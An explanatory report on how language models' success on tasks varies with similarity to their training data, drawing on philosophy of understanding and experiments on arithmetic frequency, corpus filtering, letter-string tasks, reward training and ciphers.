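# Solving problems without understanding: how AI success varies with similarity to training data

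## What it means to solve a problem without understanding it

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which now write software, answer medical questions and work on research mathematics. But researchers have often found that a model solves a task in its usual form and fails on a version that follows the same rule but rarely appears in writing, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10, or a famous riddle with one detail changed. One explanation is that the model learned features that tend to accompany right answers instead of learning the rule, and those features stop helping when the task looks different. People often describe this as solving problems without understanding them.

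Researchers have tested that explanation's predictions on arithmetic, ciphers, chess and many other tasks. To interpret their results, readers need to know what a model learns from and what understanding would add to a right answer.

### How developers train a language model

Developers first train a neural network to predict text. They collect web pages, books and other text, now trillions of words, and hide part of each passage, usually the next word. The network predicts the hidden text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers so that the correct word gets a slightly higher probability. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the network, after enough repetitions, as a complex statistical model of how the words and phrases in its data correlate. Researchers call a network at this stage a base model.

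A base model does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and on human judgments about which of two responses is better. They also train it on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and training raises the probability of whatever the model wrote in its successful attempts. Models that learn in this way to write out intermediate steps before answering are called reasoning models.

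At every stage of training, the network is adjusted mainly according to its output. A guess based on word association earns the same credit as one based on working out the facts if both name the same word. This doesn't mean that training can only produce associations. Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading developers of today's models, has argued that good enough prediction forces a network to extract the rules behind the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) retells his example of a detective story. To predict the culprit's name on the last page, a network needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in that particular plot, because a shortcut such as always guessing the butler isn't good enough. The argument is strongest where shortcuts fail often enough to reduce the network's accuracy, but in a great many passages they work quite well.

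A model's training distribution is the mix of texts and tasks it learned from, including how often each kind occurred. Sums in base 10 are very common in it, and sums in base 9 are rare. A test item is similar to the training data to the extent that the model learned from things like it. Researchers call an item out of distribution when it is unlike the training data in some stated respect. Similarity is always a matter of degree. A base-9 sum, for example, is rarely written down, but it uses familiar digits and the familiar procedure of carrying.

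The extreme case of similarity is contamination, where the training data contain test items or close copies of them. If an exam and its answer key were on a public website when developers collected their training text, a high score on that exam may reflect recall. Even with the copies removed, a test can still closely resemble the training data, because researchers have traditionally drawn training and test items from the same source and merely kept them apart. Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out in *Machine understanding* (2026) that success on such held-out items shows generalisation beyond the training set, but not necessarily beyond the training distribution.

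### A right answer from word associations

In *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of working out what "it" refers to in the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster". A reader who knows what passing involves can work out that the overtaking vehicle must be the faster one. A model that has learned from a large body of English text that "sports car" goes with "fast" and "mail truck" with "slow" can give the same answer from those correlations alone. If "faster" is changed to "slower", the same correlations still lead to the right answer, which is now the mail truck.

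The association between sports cars and speed is a proxy, a feature that went with the right answer in training but does not make it right. The answer is right because of the rule that a vehicle passing another is going faster. The rule and the association give different answers if the vehicles are swapped, so that the mail truck passes the sports car because it is going faster. The rule then gives the mail truck, while the association still gives the sports car. Many of the experiments on this subject are more elaborate versions of that swap.

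Mitchell's sentences follow the pattern of the Winograd schema challenge, a test that Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2012. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, and that difference can change what a pronoun refers to. The designers meant the schemas to be hard to answer by simply searching the web. In a 2016 competition the winning program got 58% right, hardly better than guessing. By 2021 language models scored about 97% on one widely used set, roughly the human level, but many of the schemas in that set turned out to be solvable by associations like the one in the sports-car example.

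Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had meanwhile built WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 sentences from which they discarded those that a fairly simple AI method could solve easily. Scores on it started much lower but rose to nearly 90% as models grew, against about 94% for people. When a follow-up study credited models only for getting both sentences of a pair right, they were again much less accurate than people. Larger models may have come closer to the rule, or they may have picked up finer correlations that the filter missed, and the headline scores are consistent with both explanations.

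The sports-car sentence shows only that a proxy could produce the right answer, but Mitchell and Krakauer recount a case in which researchers showed that one did, in an early language model called BERT. Each test item gave an argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The model then had to pick the statement consistent with the argument, either that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. BERT came close to human performance. One research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict which one was correct. When the group altered the dataset so that these words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy dropped to about the level of random guessing. BERT is tiny by current standards, and its failure is not evidence about any later model. But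 researchers can test later models the same way, by removing the proxy while keeping the task and measuring how much accuracy remains.

### Three views of understanding

Philosophers disagree about what a system like BERT lacks, and the disagreement determines what an experiment could show.

On one view, understanding is an inner state that no performance can prove. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know. Rules in English tell him which characters to hand back in response to others, and he identifies the characters purely by shape. The people outside call some of the batches stories, others questions, and what he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers match a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a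 program does only what he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

Searle first took up the reply that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand. He answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that this begs the question, since they never claimed that the man would be aware of the understanding. Searle accepted that understanding has degrees, as his own French was better than his German, but he insisted that the computer had none at all.

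Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. Block imagines programmers listing every exchange two parties could type within an hour in which at least one party's contributions make sense. The list is unimaginably long but finite. A machine searches it for exchanges that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types out its next sentence. The machine converses sensibly whatever the interrogator says, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. He compares it with a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) disputes Block's inference, arguing that the machine's linguistic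 behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ possible strings of twenty words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but an hour of conversation contains many sentences, so there are still far too many sensible conversations to store. Any real system stores only a tiny fraction of the possible cases and has to do something else when it meets a case it hasn't stored. We can then start to learn how the system works from its behaviour.

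Functional accounts treat understanding as whatever supports success under changed conditions. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, while EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time. On one imagined assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out air friction, which the measurements include. But if the table has entries for one and two seconds and none in between, LOOK-UP cannot answer a question about 1.5 seconds. EQUATION can handle this new case despite its lower score, and returns about 11 metres.

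Accounts of this kind disagree over whether understanding is the ability itself or the inner model that produces it. Queloz and Beckmann report that Robert Brandom equates understanding with practical mastery, a view they resist. They argue that people ask whether a pilot or a doctor understands the job because understanding indicates competence that is likely to hold up in new situations, which past performance under routine conditions predicts poorly. But they distinguish this competence, which is a matter of what someone does, from understanding, which is a mental model of how the parts of a domain depend on one another. This report uses a functional definition that draws on both views. To understand a task is to have a usable model of what makes an answer right, so that success survives changes to the task that leave the rule intact. Researchers can look for such a model inside the network,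 but most of the evidence concerns whether success survives these changes.

Not everyone who values robustness would call this understanding. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Michael Stuart counts a skill as more developed the better it withstands changes in the environment. He still denies that current and near-future algorithms understand, because on his account understanding also requires being responsible for having the skill. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but not the human, experiential kind, because they lack bodies, persistent learning and stable internal states.

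Many people now use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to describe solving a problem without understanding it. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), Dennett recalls that computers in Alan Turing's day were people, and they had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing saw that one could break the work into mechanical steps that required no understanding, so a machine could calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett sees the same idea in Darwin's theory of evolution, in which natural selection produces intricate organisms without comprehending anything.

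Dennett also argued, in remarks for the online publisher Big Think, that comprehension is an effect of many competences, whereas universities assume that competence comes from comprehension. If he is right, understanding is not a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. A system could have many of the competences that make up an understanding of arithmetic and lack several others.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a field split over which of these pictures fits language models. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on natural language, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer also raise a possibility that is easy to miss when using Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". If enormous systems of correlations come to do everything that human understanding does,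 it may make more sense to call this a new, nonhuman form of understanding than to deny that it is comprehension, and it would be unclear why anyone should still call the correlations spurious.

Experiments on unfamiliar tasks are directly relevant to the functional view, which ties understanding to success when a task changes, and also to Dennett's view, because they can show how far a competence extends. They cannot settle whether a machine has the inner state Searle had in mind. Block's machine would pass any changed version of a task because that version is already in its list, and Searle's man would pass if his rulebook were good enough. Failures would not settle the question either, because Searle's claim that the computer has zero understanding did not depend on it making mistakes.

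### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar items of equal difficulty

Suppose two sets of problems follow the same rule and are equally hard, but one resembles the training data much more than the other. A solver that applies the rule should be about equally accurate on both, while a solver that relies on proxies should do worse on the unfamiliar set, because the proxies come from the familiar cases.

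Holding $d$ fixed is difficult because unfamiliar items are often harder too. Long multiplications, for example, are rarer in text than short ones and also take more steps. A solver that applies the rule but makes an error on 1% of steps will get a five-step problem right about 95% of the time ($0.99^5$) and a twenty-step problem right about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). Its accuracy would be lower on rarer problems, just as a proxy-user's is, even though it uses no proxies. A correlation between rarity and error is therefore weak evidence that a solver uses proxies. Researchers try to control for difficulty by matching the number of steps or by measuring how well people do on the same items. People are an imperfect gauge because they too have had far more practice with base 10 than with base 9.

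The size of a drop can mislead too. If a model recalls the correct answers to half of the familiar items, and its rule gives the right answer 80% of the time on everything else, it will score 90% on familiar items and 80% on unfamiliar ones. The ten-point gap is evidence of recall, but the 80% is evidence of a rule that mostly works. Accuracy on unfamiliar items therefore matters at least as much as the size of the drop, and a model that drops to the level of guessing, as BERT did, is very different from one that loses a few points. Equal accuracy on both sets doesn't prove that a solver has the rule either, because the same proxy may work on both, just as the sports-car associations gave the right answer equally often for "faster" and "slower".

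A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes cognitive scientists' distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she misreads the question. A base model may fail the same kind of test because it cannot reply in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show competence. Comparisons with people are also often unequal, since human participants may get instructions and practice trials that the model does not. An experiment with a changed rule therefore needs a check that the model took in the change.

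The remaining quantity is similarity itself. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training text, so researchers usually have to estimate how close an item lies to it. They have five main ways of doing so:

- For the few models with open training text, they can count how often the words or numbers in a test item occur in it.
- They can change one rule of a familiar task and state the change, as in base-9 addition, which gives an altered-rule task (many papers call it a counterfactual task).
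- They can change the surface of a problem, meaning its wording, numbers or layout, while the method of solution stays the same, and such a change is a perturbation.
- They can construct situations that do not occur in practice, such as chess positions that no ordinary game would reach.
- They can use problems that people wrote after the model's training ended, so that the training data cannot contain them, though it may well contain older problems much like them.

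## Models whose training text can be counted

When a model's training text is open, researchers can count how often the words, numbers or names in a test item occur in it. EleutherAI, a research collective, released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents, along with models trained on it. The Allen Institute for AI has also released its OLMo models and their training text. With open text, researchers can also change the text, train a new model on it and measure how accuracy changes, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation in a finished model.

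### Frequent numbers and frequent facts

In an early experiment, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), a few solved multiplication problems followed by a question such as "What is 23 times 18?" (*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, 2022). The first number was always below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. The researchers counted how often each first number occurs in the Pile, then compared the model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of these numbers with its accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

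With two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for common numbers than for rare ones. Even the rare numbers in this test occur millions of times in the Pile. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. The 77.6-point gap widened to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number and the correct answer occur within five words of each other, as one would expect if the model partly recalled products instead of calculating them.

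The gap was much smaller on easier operations. GPT-J got 88.2% of addition problems right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, produced almost no gap once the model was given eight examples.

I don't think recall accounts for all of the 77.6 points, because frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 for anyone. Comparing 23 with 24 avoids most of this problem, since the two numbers are nearly the same size.

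For factual questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers report both correlational and causal evidence for this. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents. Accuracy depended less on the number of relevant training documents when a model could look up documents before answering.

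But no rule leads to a stranger's birthday, so anyone who answers correctly must have come across it. A dependence on frequency here therefore doesn't suggest that a model uses proxies where it could have used a rule. The dependence does matter for reliability, because most facts are rare. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), still treats rare knowledge as an open problem and argues that current evaluation practices obscure how models perform on it.

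### Popularity judgments

People write more about famous things, so how often a name appears in the training text is a fairly good proxy for popularity. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested whether models' judgments of popularity follow this count. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on which two OLMo models were trained. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two was more popular, and used its answers to build a ranking.

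They compared rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between a model's ranking and the number of mentions averaged 0.74 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.80 for the one with 32 billion. The correlation between Wikipedia page views and the number of mentions was 0.76.

These figures look stronger than they are because the researchers selected the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned names of each kind, and the two extremes are easy to tell apart. The larger model's correlation fell to 0.31 among the rarely mentioned names alone and was 0.51 among the frequently mentioned ones. Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. But they report only correlations with exposure, and never compare the models'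 rankings with page views directly. Their figures do show that, among rare names, the number of mentions predicts the models' rankings (0.31) better than it predicts page views (0.10). The researchers measured these correlations in two finished models and did not vary the number of mentions to see whether the judgments would change.

### Word frequencies in a corpus and a benchmark

A model's accuracy depends on its size, its training method and its training text. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied only the training text to isolate its effect.

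They measured how closely a corpus matches a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by a quantity called word-level unigram cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

Here $Q(w)$ is the share of the benchmark's words that are $w$, and $P(w)$ is the share of the corpus's words that are $w$. The sum runs over each distinct word in the benchmark. The term $-\log_2 P(w)$ measures in bits how rare a word is in the corpus. A word that is one in every 1,024 words of the corpus scores 10 bits, and a word that is one in every 2,048 scores 11. The cross-entropy is the average of these scores, weighted by how often each word occurs in the benchmark. If it is one bit lower for one corpus than for another, the benchmark's words are twice as common in the first corpus, on a geometric average.

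The measure ignores word order. It is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, and a term that depends only on the benchmark. That term is the same for every corpus but can differ between benchmarks, so the measure can rank corpora for one benchmark but cannot compare benchmarks with each other.

The researchers used four English web corpora and models with about 400 million, 1.3 billion and 3.4 billion parameters. They tested each model on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, rather than having it write one.

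On every benchmark, models trained on corpora with lower cross-entropy were more accurate. On a set of easy school science questions, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had a cross-entropy of 11.19 bits, and the largest models trained on it reached 73.7% accuracy. C4, an older general collection, had a cross-entropy of 11.65 bits, and its models reached 60.8%. The order reversed on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. C4 had the lower cross-entropy there, and its models reached 49.0%, against 46.6% for FineWeb-Edu, so neither corpus was better on both tests.

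Some of the ten benchmarks add little to this result. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, models trained on the three corpora scored between 23.8% and 25.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The order of the scores matches the cross-entropies, but it means little because the models showed hardly any ability on the exam.

All four corpora contain nearly every word in the benchmarks, so missing vocabulary doesn't explain the differences either. The corpora differ in how often those words appear, but also in subject, style and editing. A collection of educational pages, for example, contains more explanations of school science as well as more of its vocabulary. Kim and colleagues therefore call this part of their evidence associational.

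### Filtering one corpus

Their second experiment used a single corpus. The researchers pooled the words of seven benchmarks and calculated how much the cross-entropy would change if they removed each document. They ranked the documents by this change and kept the best 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. For each share, they trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens each, using different random seeds, and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered corpus.

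With a web corpus called DCLM, average accuracy on the seven targeted benchmarks rose with each stricter level of filtering. The rise was almost perfectly linear as cross-entropy fell ($r = -0.997$), at about 14 percentage points per bit. Accuracy on four other benchmarks, not used in the selection, fluctuated without a trend. With FineWeb-Edu, the slope was about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from discarding the first fifth of the documents.

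The slopes describe a larger change in cross-entropy than the filter made. Keeping the best fifth of DCLM lowered cross-entropy by about a quarter of a bit. In FineWeb-Edu, cross-entropy fell from 11.32 to 10.93 bits, and accuracy rose from 59.1% to 61.9%.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of corpora because the researchers chose what to change. The documents came from one source and every model trained on the same number of tokens, so neither the source nor the amount of text can explain the result. The four untargeted benchmarks serve as a control, because we would expect accuracy to rise on them too if the filter had only removed badly written pages.

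Contamination might have produced the same pattern, since a document that contains test questions also shares their vocabulary. To check, the researchers removed DCLM documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a test item, then filtered and trained again. In a matched pair of runs, 3.4 of the original 4.1 points of improvement remained.

So selecting documents that resemble a benchmark raises accuracy on that benchmark, at least in these models. I don't think the experiment shows that word frequency itself is the cause. Documents that use words such as "photosynthesis" and "chlorophyll" often also explain how plants make food, which would help a model that learned rules as well as one that learned proxies. Another selection method, which compared the meanings of documents and benchmarks, also raised targeted accuracy but lowered the cross-entropy less. Separating the effect of words from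 that of content would require something like training on the same documents with different wording, and Kim and colleagues suggest paraphrasing as a next step.

The scoring method also limits the conclusion. Taking the most probable option as a model's answer partly measures how familiar the wording is, so some link between word frequencies and scores is built into the test. The models were also base models that answered without working through the problem first, so the experiment can't show whether the same dependence survives in models trained to follow instructions or write out their reasoning. Even among base models, cross-entropy failed to rank corpora correctly for benchmarks of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Razeghi and colleagues had found a frequency effect in arithmetic by counting the particular numbers in each question, so overall word frequencies may be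 too coarse to pick up such an effect.

The researchers also tested one larger model, with 30 billion parameters. They continued training it either on about 2 trillion tokens of a full production mixture or on 200 billion tokens with a filtered web portion. The filtered run scored 74.3% on MMLU, compared with 75.6% for the full mixture and 71.2% before this extra training. This suggests the filter picks useful documents at this scale too, but the published comparison has no randomly selected set of 200 billion tokens, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filter.

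### Letter strings with a known training set

None of these experiments controls what a model knows about the rule it has to apply. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built DataAlchemy, an artificial set of tasks that let them control this completely. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

The tasks use strings of letters and two main operations. The first, which I'll call "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. The second, "shift", moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction "rotate, shift", the correct intermediate step is NCCY and the answer is CCYN. The researchers trained models from scratch on worked examples of this kind, then tested them on examples that differed from the training examples in known ways.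 They also further trained two existing models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion), on the same kind of examples and repeated the main tests on them.

The table gives the percentage of test items on which the whole output, including the steps and the answer, was exactly right. A dash means the researchers reported no exact figure for that condition.

| Test condition | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
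|---|---|---|---|
| Same combination of operations as in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of operations seen in training | 0.01 | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One operation seen in training, one never seen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only operations never seen in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three or five letters instead of four | 0 | – | – |
| One operation instead of two | – | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations instead of two | – | 0 | 0.26 |
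| Noise in 5% of the input | – | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| Noise in 30% of the input | – | 1.09 | 0.22 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written-out reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The zeros in the third and fourth rows are weak evidence for this. If "shift" never occurs in the training set, the model cannot learn what its symbol means, and a person would fail too. Some tests with unfamiliar letters are weak evidence for the same reason, since a model that has never encountered N to Z cannot work out their alphabetical order.

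The second row is much more informative, because the models had learned both operations. In one version, the training set contained "rotate, shift", "shift, rotate" and "shift, shift", and the test was "rotate, rotate". The models got the intermediate step right every time but the final answer in only 0.01% of cases.

This could happen because, in the training set, the second operation was always "shift" when the first was "rotate". A model could therefore shift after every initial rotation without reading the second instruction, and this would never cause an error in training. The errors fit this proxy. In a related test, a model trained only on "rotate, shift" received HUSP with the instruction "rotate, rotate". It correctly wrote UHFC, then shifted to get HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because two rotations of 13 places return every letter to where it started.

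Proxies of this kind sometimes give right answers. The researchers trained models only on "rotate, shift" and tested them on "shift, rotate". The models got every intermediate step wrong but every final answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order. When the researchers replaced rotation with reversing the string, so that the order mattered, the models got every intermediate step and every final answer wrong.

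The failures with other lengths have a similar explanation. Every string in the training set had four letters, and a model given five letters still produced a four-letter answer. Accuracy on other lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text so that it exposed the model to a range of lengths. The noise tests are harder to interpret because some of them delete a letter or an operation, which changes the problem itself and not just how it is written.

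How much skill the models lacked is also debatable. A model generally learned a new combination quickly once examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues describe such training as a patch that slightly extends what the model has covered. But if a few examples let a model handle a combination on strings it had never seen, it presumably already had most of the skill and only needed to learn to read the second instruction. I find this explanation at least as plausible for new combinations of operations. It is less convincing for new arrangements of familiar letters, where a little extra training helped mainly when the added strings were close to the test strings.

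The researchers also offer a theorem. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it limits the expected error on a test as follows:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta$$

$R_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the training set, $B$ is the largest error possible on any item, and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no items in common. The formula gives only an upper limit on the test error. For a new combination of operations, no test item can occur in training, so $\Delta = 1$ and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest error possible. Any model would satisfy that limit, whether it had learned both operations perfectly or learned nothing, so the case for the mirage depends on the experiments.

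The results of those experiments held for models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, so greater size did not remove the problem. The Llama and Qwen results are weaker evidence than they look, because both models had just been trained extensively on a very narrow set of examples. We can't infer from these results how well either model would rotate and shift letters if asked in plain English.

### Rewarding answers on chains of mixed length

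In DataAlchemy, the models learned by imitating worked solutions. Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct final answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when this kind of training produces a general method in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

Their basic task gives the model a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains of $n$ points each, and a starting point on one of them. The model has to name the end of that chain. It may write down other points first, but it gets a reward only if the first chain end it writes is the right one. It gets no worked solutions. The efficient method is to follow the links one at a time, but the model could also move back and forth until it happened to reach the end.

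The researchers proved two results for a very simple one-layer transformer. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few links of the end, the model learns to follow the links from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training, and the training time grows roughly with $n^2$. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

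This happens because an untrained model makes many wrong moves. From a nearby starting point, a slight tendency to move forward noticeably raises the chance of reaching the right end, so the rewards reinforce that tendency. From a distant starting point, the model almost certainly jumps around before it reaches either end, and it is about equally likely to reach either one. The rewards then carry almost no information about which moves were good. The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward, which stands in for the effect of earlier training.

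The researchers then tried a more realistic case. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, and rewarded it for solving systems of simple equations in which some variables depend on others. They measured complexity by how much reasoning a problem needs and tested every version of the model on problems of complexity 15:

- Training only on problems of complexity 15 gave 52.9% accuracy.
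- Training on an even mix of complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2%.
- Training on an even mix of complexities 1 to 10, with nothing as hard as the test, gave 91.6%.

These results count against a simple version of the idea that accuracy follows similarity to the training data. The first training set matched the test exactly and gave the worst result, while the third gave a far better one despite containing no problem as complex as those in the test. Accuracy depended on whether the training set allowed the model to find a method that generalizes. The benefit of simple problems did not come only from added variety, because including them still improved accuracy substantially when the researchers kept the number of complexity levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same.

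To check how the model solved the problems, the researchers also had a language model examine 100 correct solutions to a version in which the relevant variables formed a single chain. It classified 98 of them as tracing the chain back from the question and then calculating forward, which is the natural procedure for such a problem. This looks like understanding in the functional sense, though only within one family of problems and over a modest increase in complexity, from 10 to 15.

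Including easy examples in the training data is not always enough. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that models trained only on very simple problems also failed on the hardest ones. Their theorem would allow the one-layer model to succeed in that case, so the theory doesn't fully describe what happens in a real language model.

The two studies don't support the conclusion that models learn rules from rewards but only proxies from imitation. They used different tasks, and the DataAlchemy models that failed on new lengths had mostly trained on a single length. Rewards alone were not enough in the equation task, where the model trained only on hard problems failed despite having the same kind of reward. A fair comparison would train one model by imitation and another by reward, on the same task with the same mix of lengths.

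### Cause and scale

These experiments show that the choice of training data can cause a model to succeed or fail on a particular kind of test, but the models were fairly small. The filtering experiment used models with 1.3 to 3.3 billion parameters, the reward experiments used models with about 3 billion, and the largest DataAlchemy test involved further training of a model with 14 billion. The OLMo evidence on popularity, at 32 billion parameters, is only a correlation.

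The causal results also point to different mechanisms. Training on documents that resembled a benchmark improved performance on it, but in the equation task, a training set less like the test gave much better results than one that matched it. I think this is because the tests require different things. If a model mainly needs facts and familiar wording, more text of the same kind should help. If a short procedure solves every case, the training data need to lead the model to that procedure, and very similar examples may not.

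Today's leading models are probably much larger than any of these and have had far more varied training, so these failures and successes may not carry over to them. Because their training text is private, researchers have to estimate indirectly how similar a problem is to it, for example by comparing models' accuracy on ciphers whose answers are common sentences with their accuracy on ciphers whose answers are rare ones.

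## Ciphers, number bases and alphabets in common and rare versions

Even when developers keep their training text private, researchers can compare two versions of a task that need the same procedure but differ in how often they appear on the public web. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave a general argument for why the rarer version should be harder for a language model, and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

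Autoregression is another name for the next-word prediction on which developers train base models. McCoy and colleagues argue that we can foresee a system's weaknesses by looking at the job that shaped it. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden seeds. A network shaped by predicting web text should likewise do best when a task requires it to produce the kind of text the web contains, even if the task has a single right answer that has nothing to do with popularity. This led to three predictions:

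- Models are more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones, even when the two are equally complex.
- They are more accurate when the right answer is likely text, such as an ordinary English sentence, than when it is unlikely text, such as a jumble of words.
- They are sometimes more accurate when the input is likely text, but this matters less than the answer.

The eleven test tasks were shift ciphers, a cipher based on keyboard positions, Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, swapping articles with the word before them, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplying, applying a linear function and giving public figures' birthdays. How common the input was mattered far more for birthdays, which a model has to recall, than for any other task. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least mentioned. The other ten tasks depend on procedures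 that work equally well for common and rare cases.

### Common and rare versions of a task

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and the reader moves each letter back. Suppose the shift is 13 and the encoded message is "Fgnl urer!" Counting 13 places back from F, and continuing from A to Z, gives S. In the same way, G, N and L become T, A and Y, and "urer" becomes "here", so the message is "Stay here!" Anyone who can do this can also decode a shift of 12 or 2.

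GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, far better when the shift was a common one. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. The prompt always named the shift and included an example. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in the C4 web corpus. Writers use 1 to explain the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, because GPT-4 decoded only 2% of messages with a shift of 2, which lies between 1 and 3.

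GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training text may contain a different mix of documents from C4, which is a risk whenever researchers estimate frequencies from a substitute collection.

They found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

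| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put English into Pig Latin (move the first consonants to the end, add "-ay") | The same, but add "-uv" | 39 | 13 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Join the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Calculate $\tfrac{9}{5}x + 32$ (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Calculate $\tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$ | 33 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse order | 80 | 32 |

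Some of these pairs are more convincing than others. People would probably also be slower at picking out second letters or sorting words backwards, though McCoy and colleagues did not test this. But adding "-uv" takes as much work as adding "-ay". They also made a finer comparison between real variants of Pig Latin, which differ by one letter in how they treat words that start with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 42% for the most common variant to 23% for a rare one.

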